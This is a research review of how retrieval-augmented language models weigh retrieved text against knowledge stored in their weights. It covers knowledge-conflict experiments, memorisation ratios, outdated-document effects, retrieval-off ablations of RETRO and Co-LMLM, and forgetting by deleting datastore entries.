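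They also don't report how often Google returned the right answer to these 80 questions. They do for Natural Questions, where the search was not the main obstacle. The answer appeared in the 50 retrieved paragraphs for 85.0% of the questions, but the model got only 32.7% right. When it received passages that people had marked as evidence, it got 61.7% right.

Much of that loss probably arose when the system chose its final answer. It wrote four answers for each of the 50 paragraphs and kept the one of these 200 that Gopher gave the highest probability. If one paragraph contains an outdated answer and another the current one, this rule may favour the outdated one because Gopher's weights also make it likely. Gopher would then have followed both paragraphs, and its weights would have affected only the choice between the two answers. Better ways of scoring the 200 answers raised the result on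 Natural Questions to 38.4% with the same search results.

### Tests from 2026

More recent models also take new facts from a datastore when their weights lack them. The clearest evidence comes from *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026), which tested three models from 2024 whose training data ended before that year. Their datastore held 513 short, dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025, such as who was the world's richest person on a given day. For each question, the search returned the four closest facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with the datastore.

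| Model | One fact from 2024–25 | Facts from before 2024 | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3 → 80.3 | 46.0 → 10.8 | 45.5 → 45.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.5 → 84.0 | 55.9 → 27.0 | 62.6 → 63.5 |
| GPT-4o | 14.8 → 86.7 | 61.3 → 9.9 | 67.3 → 64.9 |

The first column repeats the Atlas result with a larger effect. It is also an easier test, because the datastore was tiny and Liu and colleagues had written each question from one of its entries. With the datastore, GPT-4o scored 50.5% on questions that required several facts from different dates and 25.4% on questions that required combining facts about different subjects. Four retrieved facts may not have been enough for some of these questions, so the lower scores don't show that the model didn't use the retrieved text.

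The second column covers the case that Atlas could not, in which the weights often contain the answer but the datastore comes from the wrong years. One such question is who was the richest person in March 2014. GPT-4o answered 61.3% of these questions correctly without a datastore, but only 9.9% with the newer one. The retrieved text displaced knowledge that the model had, which is the opposite of override.

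The prompt is a large part of the reason, however, because it restricted the models to the retrieved facts, none of which dated from before 2024. The scores also don't distinguish a model that named the richest person of 2024 from one that replied that the facts did not contain the answer.

Results from Liu and colleagues' own system, Chronos, show that the older knowledge was still available to the model. Chronos first prompts the model to write down relevant past facts from memory, then adds them to the retrieved ones. GPT-4o scored 64.0% on the older questions with Chronos and 6.3% without that step, so the model used its own knowledge once it was part of the supplied evidence.

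The same models kept their scores on general knowledge questions, such as one about the brightest star in the night sky, although the datastore had nothing on these subjects, so they must have answered from their weights. The questions were multiple-choice, which may have made the retrieved facts easier to disregard. Those facts were also obviously irrelevant, whereas a list of the richest people in recent years looks like an answer to the question about 2014.

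Liu and colleagues compared results with and without a datastore, but did not compare indexes from different years. *HopRefusalBench* (2026), which tests whether models that can search refuse to answer defective multi-step questions, includes such a comparison on a newer and much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B. Replacing a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with a 2019 copy moved the main score only from 42.9% to 44.4%. With either copy, however, search led the model to answer about a fifth of the questions that it had correctly refused without search. The questions were not chosen for having different answers in different years, and the swap probably had little effect because the two copies agreed on most of the relevant information.

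A newer index can also still support old answers. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compares 2024 and 2025 copies of the documentation and code for LangChain, a software library. Only one of the facts needed to answer a set of programmers' questions from 2023 and 2024 lacked support in the 2025 copy. Swapping the two copies would therefore change few answers to these questions, even if the model relied completely on its index.

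Developers often add new text to a datastore without deleting the old. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) tests this with a 7-billion-parameter model and four sets of changing facts, such as software settings and version numbers. With ordinary retrieval from a store that kept the outdated values, accuracy was between 20% and 47%. It rose to between 95% and 100% when the store automatically retired a value as soon as a newer one contradicted it, so the low scores came from the contents of the datastore, not from the model's weights. A full year swap avoids this problem because it removes most of the outdated statements when it adds the new ones.

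Small changes after a swap also need to be checked against chance, since many current systems give different answers when run twice on the same question. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) measures how often answers agree between repeated runs with one datastore, and subtracts how often they agree between runs with two different ones. The system kept the same DeepSeek model while its datastore of web pages grew to seven times as many parts. On Natural Questions, the larger datastore changed the meaning of answers in 10.3% of comparisons beyond the normal variation between runs, while accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Many of the changes cancelled out, so most of them would not have shown up in accuracy alone.

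Most answers did not change when the datastore grew, although on average only 1.2 of the eight retrieved documents stayed the same. The new documents may have contained the same answers as the old ones, or the model may have produced the answers from its weights. The stable answers fit either explanation, because the datastore did not move to another year and so the new text did not have to contradict the old.

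## When does a model answer from its weights against the retrieved text?

After someone replaces a whole index, an outdated answer can come from the model's weights or from a search that returned the wrong passage. Experimenters can rule out the search by keeping the passage and changing only the answer inside it. For example, they might edit a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 so that it names Taiwan instead. If they then ask the model whom the US fought in the First World War, the answer "Taiwan" comes from the passage and "Germany" comes from the model's weights.

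This swap tests only the reader, the part of the system that turns a question and its passages into an answer. It doesn't measure how often the search would find the passage or what other passages it would return. The edited text is also usually false, so a model that ignores it may be giving the true answer. The test measures which source the answer came from, so a high score for following the text doesn't mean the answers are accurate.

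### The memorisation ratio

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced the usual measure. They keep only the questions that the model answers correctly with the unedited passage, then edit the passage and ask again. The share of original answers is p_o, and the share of substituted answers is p_s:

memorisation ratio = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

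Suppose 50 questions pass the first step. After the edit, the model gives the original answer to 10 of them, the substituted answer to 30, and some other answer to 10. Then p_o is 0.2, p_s is 0.6, and the ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 25%.

The ratio excludes answers that are neither the original nor the substitute. A model that gave one original answer, three substituted ones and 46 others would also score 25%, even though the edit had disrupted nearly all its answers. A low ratio is also ambiguous, because the model may have followed the passage over an answer stored in its weights, or its weights may never have held the answer.

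### One passage at a time

Longpre and colleagues trained T5 models on Natural Questions, giving them the top passage from a DPR search with each question. They then tested the models on passages known to contain the answer, replacing it with another of the same type, such as a different person or date. According to Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, in the main result the models gave the original answer 17% of the time and the substituted one 47% of the time. The original therefore made up 27% of the responses that matched either answer.

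The remaining 36% of answers matched neither. In a hand-checked sample of 40 such answers, nearly half appeared nowhere in the passage. For example, one edited passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird". Some of this disruption comes from the editing, not from a conflict. When Longpre and colleagues replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter", the model still gave a different answer at least 15% of the time.

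The ratio depended heavily on whether the answer had appeared in the model's question-answering training. It was 29.5% on the training questions and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. Most of the override therefore came from answers the model learned in question-answering training, and little came from its earlier training on general text. Chen and colleagues later found the same pattern in a different reader.

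Larger models more often answered from their weights against the retrieved passage. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% for a 60-million-parameter model to at least 50% for an 11-billion-parameter model.

The versions that Longpre and colleagues trained on lower-ranked passages, which contained the answer less often, also had higher ratios. This makes sense because when a training passage lacks the answer, the reader can only get the question right from its weights. If this happens often, it learns to disregard the passages.

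Training can also make a model less likely to answer from its weights against the retrieved text. When Longpre and colleagues added edited passages to the training data, with the substituted answer marked as correct, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unedited questions with unfamiliar answers rose by 7 points.

### Reading many passages

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with Fusion-in-Decoder, a reader that processes up to 100 passages separately and then writes one answer from all of them. They changed the answer in every retrieved passage that mentioned it. The table shows the results on Natural Questions, in percentages.

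| Passages in training | Passages in test | Training set-up retrieves the answer | Original answers | Substituted answers | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.5 | 10.1 | 61.1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 72.9 | 3.0 | 69.5 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 72.9 | 2.7 | 53.1 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 83.1 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 88.7 | 1.1 | 71.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 88.7 | 2.4 | 64.5 | 3.6 |

Override almost disappears here because of how the readers were trained, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier study. When all readers were tested with a single passage, the one trained on one passage had a ratio of 14.1%, while those trained on 5 and 100 had ratios of 4.2% and 1.5%. Readers follow their passages more when their training passages contained the answer more often, which Longpre and colleagues also found when they varied the quality of the search.

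Search quality is only part of the explanation. On TriviaQA, a single passage contained the answer 67.1% of the time, more often than on Natural Questions, yet the ratio was higher, at 34.8%. With 100 passages, the ratio fell to 8.5%. The reader's design may also matter. Lewis and colleagues' RAG model, which processes each passage separately and averages the results, had a ratio of 15.3% with five passages, compared with 4.8% for Fusion-in-Decoder, though RAG's search also found the answer less often.

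Chen and colleagues used a reader with 770 million parameters. They warned that answering from the weights against the retrieved text would not stay rare in models that store much more knowledge.

### When the passages disagree

Chen and colleagues also tried editing only a random half of the passages that mentioned the answer, which averaged about 17 of the 100 passages for each question. The model then gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substituted one 25%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%. They conclude that the model uses its weights to choose between conflicting passages. The text may also have contributed to the preference for the original answer, because the unedited parts of a changed passage still fit that answer.

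The model's answers depended more on a few top passages than on which answer most passages contained. Changing the answer in the top-ranked quarter of the passages that mentioned it altered about 30% of the model's answers, compared with 8% for a random quarter. When Chen and colleagues changed every passage except the three the model attended to most, it still gave the original answer 69% of the time.

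In another test, they changed sentences such as "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" to say that the team *did not* win. Even when they negated every sentence containing the answer, the model with 100 passages still gave that answer 71% of the time. The model could have copied "1995" from the negated sentences, so this result doesn't show that its weights overrode the text. A test for override has to remove the old answer from the text as well as the support for it.

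### Outdated passages beside current ones

Real datastores often contain conflicting passages because old pages stay in them. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, measured how such conflicts affect larger models. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024, extracted facts that had changed, and wrote 96,124 questions about them, using 10,000 for testing. They included the current date and the date of every passage in each prompt, and told the model to prefer the most recent information.

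The table compares two sets of three passages. The first contains the current passage and two that are merely related to the question. The second replaces one of the related passages with one that gives an outdated version of the fact. The table omits the remaining answers, which expressed uncertainty.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
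|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

The runs without an outdated passage are a better test of whether the model's weights override the retrieved text. Llama 3.1's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, so for most of these facts its weights can hold only the older answer. Yet it gave a wrong answer in less than 5% of cases, so its weights rarely overrode a current passage when nothing else in the prompt contradicted it.

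When an outdated passage is present, the source of the errors is less clear. The model may have simply copied the passage, or it may have favoured it because it agreed with the model's weights, as Chen and colleagues suggest for their smaller reader. Ouyang and colleagues did not separate these two explanations.

Passage order also affected accuracy, in opposite directions for different models. Llama 3.1 70B was correct 88.4% of the time with the newest passage first and 73.5% with the oldest first. Qwen2.5 7B scored 41.4% and 63.9%, respectively. Every prompt included the dates, so neither model used them consistently.

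Making the search favour recent pages did not reliably keep outdated ones from the reader. The top five results still included an outdated page for half of the questions. This search also found the current page for only 70% of questions, compared with 87% for an ordinary search.

### An outdated document against a correct answer

The opposite of override occurs when a model has the right answer in its weights but answers wrongly because of the retrieved text. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied this in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, using 317 cases in which official guidance had changed. One case was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overturn the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. For each model, the researchers took the questions it answered correctly without retrieval, added one outdated document, and counted how many answers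 became wrong.

When the prompt presented the document neutrally, giving only its year, Llama 3.1 8B lost 30% of its correct answers to medical questions and Qwen2.5 7B lost 37%. Adding an instruction to follow the document over prior knowledge raised these losses to 66% and 75%. These figures come from about 50 questions per model.

With that instruction, four open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters lost between 17% and 91% of their correct answers, depending on the subject. Llama 3.1 70B had both the smallest loss, 17% in software, and the largest, 91% in medicine. Ahmed and colleagues found no consistent difference between small and large models. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5 lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers, 12 of 46 in law, and 4 of 33 in software and platform policy.

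The prompts behind the 17–91% range labelled the outdated document "most current", so those rates partly reflect how well the models follow a misleading instruction. The rates of 30% and 37% from neutral prompts are better evidence of the effect of outdated text alone.

As a control for the effect of adding any document at all, Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models the up-to-date document for each medical question, in the same format. None of the correct answers became wrong, and the models corrected 97–100% of the answers they had got wrong without retrieval. The damage therefore came from the content of the outdated documents.

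They then kept the outdated document fixed and changed only the question's stated date, so the advice was valid in one run and superseded in the other. Across 50 cases, the share of old answers differed by only 4 to 14 percentage points between the two dates. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The larger models could apply a stated expiry date but rarely worked one out from the dates alone.

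### Familiar facts, instructions and training

How well a model knows a fact predicts whether it will answer against the text, but only in some settings. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five recent models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed *The Dark Knight*. It measured how familiar each fact was by the number of visits to the relevant Wikipedia page. Each model received a sentence with a wrong answer, either directly before the question or as a "new source" after the model had answered. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer.

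| Model | Sentence only: obscure / well-known | After answering: obscure / well-known |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 99% | 95% / 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% / 99% | 95% / 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 97% | 96% / 95% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% / 94% | 64% / 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% / 72% | 85% / 54% |

When given the sentence alone, the setup closest to ordinary retrieval, four of the five models followed it almost every time, however famous the fact. For most of them, the fact's familiarity made a clear difference only when their own earlier answer was in the conversation.

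The models answered only 40–62% of these questions correctly without the sentence, so they often had no correct answer to abandon. That doesn't fully explain the result, because in a variant where the prompt reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it adopted the wrong answer about 98% of the time whether or not its earlier answer had been right.

The wording of the instruction had the largest effect. Told to use only the document, all five models followed it every time. Told to rely on their own knowledge, with the same document in view, they followed it between 6% of the time (GPT-5.5) and 71% (DeepSeek V3). (Jeripity Venkata also cites Longpre and colleagues as finding override in about 47% of cases, but that figure is their share of substituted answers. The share of original answers was 17%.)

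A model's familiarity with a subject is also weakly linked to its resistance to the text it is given. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) measured how much 600 statements shifted the answer probabilities of Pythia 6.9B, a model with public training data. For 73 of 122 types of open question, the statements had significantly less effect on questions about real people, places and things than on questions about invented ones. The effect also tended to be smaller when a name and its answer had appeared close together more often in the training text (correlation −0.23).

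*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were least likely to follow the text they were given on facts that change or are in dispute, and that whether a fact was of this kind predicted their resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect with questions about mostly stable facts, where only popularity mattered. Which predictor works may therefore depend on the kind of fact.

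Model size is a less reliable guide than the 2021 results suggested. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about the same fact. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53, but this is partly because small models know less. When given no false statement, Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, so they had no memorised answer to give instead of the false one.

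Other factors could outweigh size:

- The further training that turns a base model into an assistant lowered the rate of memorised answers by 13 points on average in the Qwen3 family, but raised it by 21 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral 3.
- Rewording the question changed the rate by up to 95 points in the same model.
- Replacing the one-sentence statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models favour the text more, by a median of 19 points.

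The familiarity effect also varied. It appeared clearly in 17 of the 31 models and was absent in the largest, Qwen3-32B.

A model's weights can affect how well it reads a text without supplying the answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, numbers and dates in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones, then asked nine models the same questions about both versions. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, all nine did significantly worse with the invented version. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 points. But when the models failed, they rarely gave the real-world answer. A drop in accuracy after an edit is therefore a poor measure of how often weights override the text, unless the experimenter also counts how often models give the original answer.

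## What can a model still do when retrieval is switched off?

A model that loses its datastore can still use the information stored in its weights. How much information they hold depends largely on how developers trained the model. Some models work almost normally without retrieval, while developers have trained others specifically to prevent this.

### RETRO with and without retrieval

RETRO, the 2021 model with extra attention layers for retrieved text, belongs to the first group. Borgeaud and colleagues trained it at four sizes, along with ordinary networks of the same basic design, and tested it with retrieval on and off. They measured performance on most texts in bits per byte. Like perplexity, bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts a text, but it doesn't depend on how the model divides words into tokens. The table shows the results for the largest version, with 7.5 billion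 parameters.

| Test | Ordinary network | RETRO, retrieval off | RETRO, retrieval on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, bits per byte | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| New Wikipedia articles, bits per byte | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Article summaries, bits per byte | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Wikipedia benchmark, perplexity | 10.65 | 10.40 | 2.22 |
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 69% | 70% | 73% |

Without retrieval, RETRO predicts about as well as an ordinary network that never had it. So do its three smaller versions, whose perplexity is at most 2.5% higher than the ordinary network's.

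However, the weights don't fully make up for the loss of retrieval. On web text, switching retrieval off raises the bits per byte by 18%. The effect is much larger on the Wikipedia benchmark, partly because the datastore contains copies of the test text. Retrieval makes almost no difference to article summaries because the article is already in the input, so the model needs little from the datastore or from facts stored in its weights.

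RETRO's training probably explains why it still predicts well without retrieval. Each training text was 2,048 tokens long and split into 32 chunks, the first of which never came with retrieved text. At those positions, the retrieval layers pass their input on unchanged. RETRO therefore trained without retrieval on about 3% of its tokens, or roughly 13 billion. The search also never returned passages from the same document as the training text, so the retrieved text often can't have contained the next word, and the weights had to learn to predict it. By contrast, the networks of Samuel and colleagues that did badly without retrieval had always trained with a paraphrase of the whole passage.

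Borgeaud and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they found that training can change how well a model performs without retrieval. When they added retrieval to an already trained network and trained only the new layers, its performance with retrieval off stayed exactly the same, because the old weights had not changed. When they trained all the weights, performance with retrieval off got worse.

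The result of a removal test also depends on the size of the datastore. With four billion tokens to search, the largest RETRO scored 0.78 on web text, the same as with no retrieval. Its score improved to 0.66 only with a far larger datastore. A removal test with the small datastore would have found no effect, even though the model clearly benefits from a larger one.

### What a small drop can hide

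RETRO's datastore came from the same sources as its training text, so its weights could supply many of the facts it lost when retrieval was switched off. A small drop in performance therefore doesn't show that RETRO made little use of its datastore.

Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions from its datastore and 40 from its weights, and that 30 questions belong to both groups. With retrieval on, it answers 70 correctly, and with retrieval off, 40. The drop of 30 includes only the questions that the weights can't answer, but the retrieved text may have driven anywhere from 30 to 60 of the 70 correct answers. If removal does no other harm, the drop is therefore a lower limit on how much the model used its datastore. Only swapping in a datastore that gives different answers to the shared questions can narrow the range.

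Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, built a RETRO whose datastore was its entire training text, 330 billion tokens. Retrieval still improved its predictions, with a perplexity of 8.10 at 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 10.18 for an ordinary network trained on the same text. But the ordinary network's weights had also absorbed a lot of that text. After further training on question answering, the best ordinary network answered 36.1% of Natural Questions correctly without retrieval, while the best RETRO scored 40.9% with passages from Wikipedia. On TriviaQA, the scores were 45.1% and 59.9%. The networks were trained separately, so this isn't a removal test, but it suggests how many answers can come from either the weights or the retrieved text.

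An average score can also fail to show what a model cannot produce from its weights alone. Borgeaud and colleagues gave RETRO the opening lines of *Hamlet*. With retrieval on, it found copies of the play and continued the scene almost word for word. With retrieval off, its weights were enough to imitate the style but not to reproduce the text, and it made up a dialogue in which Francisco keeps repeating "Approach me not".

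### Keeping facts out of the weights

Limited memory language models are meant to prevent the network from compensating for missing retrieval with facts stored in its weights. SILO did this by training the network on text that was not in its datastore. A limited memory model trains on the same text that supplies its datastore, but it is not trained to predict the facts in that text.

To prepare the text, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents. They used the marked documents to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which then marked the facts in about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. In the marked text, each value followed its query. For example, "Ajaccio" followed the query for Napoleon's birthplace.

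Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make every token in the text more probable. Zhao and colleagues excluded the retrieved values from this objective. When a query returned "Ajaccio", for example, training did not adjust the weights to make that word more likely, so the model was not directly trained to memorize it. The model still learned to write the query and to continue the sentence once the value was in its context.

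With lookups available, the 382-million-parameter model completed 58.1% of short factual statements correctly, compared with 52.0% for an ordinary network trained on the same text. This shows that the lookups worked, but testing whether the model's weights stored any facts requires switching the lookups off.

### Co-LMLM with its lookups blocked

In *CO-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a newer kind of limited memory model. When Co-LMLM needs a fact, it produces a single marker instead of writing a query in words. The vector the network computes at that position serves as the query, and the system inserts the text of the closest entry. A fact can be any short phrase and no longer has to fit the pattern of entity, relation and value.

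Training minimises the sum of two terms:

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), over all tokens outside the marked facts, + 0.25 · search loss

The first term is the usual loss with the facts left out. It includes the marker that opens a lookup, because the model has to learn when to use it. The search loss trains the model to find the right fact. Each fact in the training text is paired with a question it answers, and this loss pulls the vector at the marker towards that question's vector and away from those of other questions. After training, Feldman and colleagues ran the model over Wikipedia and stored about 240 million facts, each with its vector.

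Each Co-LMLM has an ordinary model for comparison, with the same design and training text, but trained on the facts that Co-LMLM skips. The table gives the scores for the 360-million-parameter version. PopQA here asks about obscure subjects, SimpleQA asks difficult questions with short answers, and T-REx consists of factual statements to complete. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supports.

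| Test | Ordinary twin | Co-LMLM, retrieval on | Co-LMLM, retrieval off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| SimpleQA | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Every score falls sharply without retrieval, so most of the model's correct short answers depend on the datastore. Feldman and colleagues conclude that the training moved factual knowledge out of the weights. The first three tests are weak evidence for that, because the twin also scores badly on them. A small network trained only on Wikipedia can answer few of these questions by itself, so its scores would also drop sharply if it had a good datastore and then lost it.

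T-REx is more informative because the twin can answer many of its questions. With retrieval on, Co-LMLM scores about the same as its twin, but with retrieval off it scores 19 points lower. The twin has stored facts in its weights that Co-LMLM has to look up. A version of Co-LMLM trained on a much larger collection of web pages also scores lower than its twin on TriviaQA with retrieval off, at 9.2 compared with 18.6.

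Co-LMLM still completes 27.4% of the T-REx statements without its datastore, so its weights hold some knowledge. Some of the correct completions may be good guesses. For example, one statement reads "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", and the expected next word is "actor", which a model could guess without knowing anything about him.

Other facts probably entered the weights because the automatic marking missed them. In a check of 25 Wikipedia articles, it missed 19 of 723 facts, so training treated those facts like any other text. Some of the questions written for the search loss also revealed facts, which Feldman and colleagues say can put them in the weights.

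Even with retrieval on, the scores don't come entirely from the datastore, because the model controls when lookups happen. When Feldman and colleagues forced a lookup before every answer, the T-REx score rose from 47.4 to 53.0, so the model must have given some of its original answers without a suitable lookup.

In a sample of PopQA questions, the model rarely overrode a correct fact that it had retrieved. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 answers from the version trained on web pages and found 45 errors. In 32 cases the search returned the wrong fact, in 12 the model did not look up the right thing, and in one it retrieved the right fact but did not give it as the answer.

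### Why are the biographies better than the twin's?

FactScore is an exception to the pattern. Without retrieval, Co-LMLM scores 18.7 and its twin scores 10.0, a difference too large to be chance. The other two versions also outscore their twins, with 18.0 against 10.4 for a smaller model and 16.2 against 11.9 for the one trained on web pages.

One possible reason is that Co-LMLM's weights contain more facts about people than the twin's do. If so, it should also do better on the question-answering tests, but it does much worse on T-REx.

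The way FactScore is calculated offers a more likely explanation. Feldman and colleagues had each model write biographies of 183 people, split the text into separate claims, and measured the share that was correct. The score ignores the number of correct claims, so a model can score higher without supplying more correct information. A model that makes 30 claims and gets 3 right scores 10%, while one that makes 16 claims and gets 3 right scores 19%.

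Vague claims also help, because "She was an American politician" is more likely to be right than a date of birth or the name of a school. Training that skips names and dates may have made Co-LMLM less likely to generate them when it can't look them up, whereas the twin has learned to fill in such details whether or not it has memorized the correct ones.

The published scores can't show whether the model's claims were vague with retrieval off, because they don't include the number or type of claims it made. Zhao and colleagues counted claims for their earlier model with retrieval on, and found about 34 per biography, compared with 32 for its twin. The same count with retrieval off, along with a check of how specific the claims were, would answer the question.

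The datastore accounts for only part of Co-LMLM's advantage over its twin on FactScore. With retrieval, Co-LMLM scores 24.2 points higher than the twin, but removing the datastore lowers its score by only 15.5 points. The remaining 8.7 points, more than a third of the advantage, must come from the different training.

### Could the block itself do harm?

Feldman and colleagues switched retrieval off by subtracting 100 from the raw score of each marker that opens or closes a lookup. Because the softmax is exponential, this divides a marker's probability relative to other words by about 10⁴³, so the model can't produce the marker and has to continue with an ordinary word.

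Like other forms of removal, the block can lower scores for reasons other than the missing facts. In training, a phrase such as "Napoleon was born in" was normally followed by a marker and then the retrieved fact. With the marker blocked, the model has to choose among words it rarely had to rank at that point, so it might hold some information about Ajaccio and still fail to produce the name. The retrieval-off scores may therefore understate what the weights contain.

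RETRO had less of this problem because it was trained partly without retrieval. In normal use, Co-LMLM continues without a lookup when no stored fact is similar enough to its query, but its training included no failed lookups.

One could test whether blocking the lookups itself impairs the model's ability to answer by blocking them and putting a passage with the answer in the model's input. If the model then answered correctly, the block would not explain its failure to answer without the passage. Feldman and colleagues added passages to the input of the version trained on web pages, which raised its T-REx score from 54.5 to 86.5, but they left the lookups on. One could also train the model briefly to answer without markers, using facts unrelated to the test. If its score rose a lot, the weights would have held more knowledge than the original test measured.

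These doubts apply more to estimates of how much knowledge remains in the weights than to whether the datastore matters. Any harm from blocking retrieval can't explain why Co-LMLM with retrieval on does so much better than its twin on TriviaQA, PopQA and SimpleQA.

### A memory made of learned vectors

A network can also depend on a separate memory that contains no text. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, built one called Engram, a large table of vectors that the model looks up using the last two or three tokens of its input. A phrase such as "Princess of Wales" always leads to the same vectors. The network then multiplies them by a number between 0 and 1, which can reduce their influence when they don't fit the context.

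Training adjusts these vectors together with the rest of the network, so they are weights stored in a table rather than a datastore as this report uses the term. An experimenter can still switch the table off because it has a fixed place in the network. When Cheng and colleagues did this, the model kept 29–44% of its scores on factual tests, with TriviaQA the lowest, and 81–93% on reading-comprehension tests, where the answer is in the supplied text.

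The 27-billion-parameter version scored 50.7% on TriviaQA with its memory, so keeping 29% of that score would leave about 15%. A network of the same total size without such a memory scored 48.8%. As with Co-LMLM on T-REx, the model relied on its separate memory for answers that an ordinary network could give from its weights.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the memory is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. They also warn that switching the memory off after training creates a mismatch, because the network had always trained with it on, so they focused on the factual and reading tests, where the results were clearest. The good reading scores show that the network as a whole still worked, although several of these tests are multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for part of the score it kept.

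Removing the memory could have lowered the factual scores even if the facts were stored elsewhere in the network's weights. Cheng and colleagues found that the memory takes over work that the early layers of an ordinary network do, such as combining the words "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a representation of one person. Without the memory, the network may fail to recognise the name and so be unable to reach the facts it has stored about her. The test can't show whether removing the memory deleted a fact or only made it unreachable.

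Engram also has no readable entries that researchers could swap for ones that give a different answer. Turning off its memory therefore shows that the model depends on the table, but not which facts, if any, the table contains.

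## Does deleting a fact from the datastore remove it from the answers?

Min and colleagues guarantee that text deleted from SILO's datastore won't contribute to any prediction. The guarantee covers only the deleted copy, not other copies of the text, paraphrases of it, or anything stored in the model's weights.

SILO's network never trained on the text in its datastore, so its weights are less likely to hold a deleted fact. In the original kNN-LM experiments, the datastore often held the network's own training text, so deleting an entry would not have removed what the weights had learned from it. But separate training text can still contain the same information. Over a quarter of SILO's training text is legal documents, and Min and colleagues warn that they didn't filter out personal information. Someone could have an email deleted from the datastore and still be named in a court decision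 that the network trained on.

Whether deleting a text is enough depends on the reason for deleting it. An author who withdraws a novel mainly wants the system to stop using that text, so deleting every copy is enough. In the Harry Potter test, doing so also removed most of the datastore's benefit. A person who wants a model to forget an address or a diagnosis needs the information itself removed, no matter which entry states it.

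### Forgetting invented authors

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard test of forgetting, with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from this material. An experimenter trains a model on all 4,000 pairs, tries to make it forget some of the authors, and compares it with a "retain model" that never trained on those authors. If the forgetting worked, the two models should behave alike. The paper tested only methods that change the model's weights, and none of them made it forget effectively.

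The test gives two scores. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical comparison between the two models on the questions to be forgotten. A value above 0.05 means the comparison found no clear difference. Model utility measures how well the model still answers questions about real authors, general facts and the remaining invented authors. It helps detect methods that make a model forget by damaging it.

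Zhao and colleagues ran the version in which the model has to forget ten authors, 5% of the material. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to use lookups, trained it on the 4,000 pairs with the retrieved values left out of the training objective, and put the facts in a datastore. Deleting the ten authors' entries raised forget quality above 0.05 without reducing utility. The strongest competing method, which trains the network away from the unwanted answers, lost some utility.

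Feldman and colleagues got the same result with Co-LMLM. They added the invented biographies to its Wikipedia datastore, trained the model on the questions, and then deleted the entries to be forgotten. In both studies, forgetting required no further training.

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't prove that two models are the same. With only 200 questions to compare, a model that still answered two or three of them correctly could easily pass. Deletion is also easier in this test because other sources are unlikely to mention an invented author, while facts about real people and places usually appear in many entries.

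A model might also pass even if its weights still hold some of the deleted facts. The model and its retain model have both learned to look facts up, so both may fail in the same way when an entry is missing.

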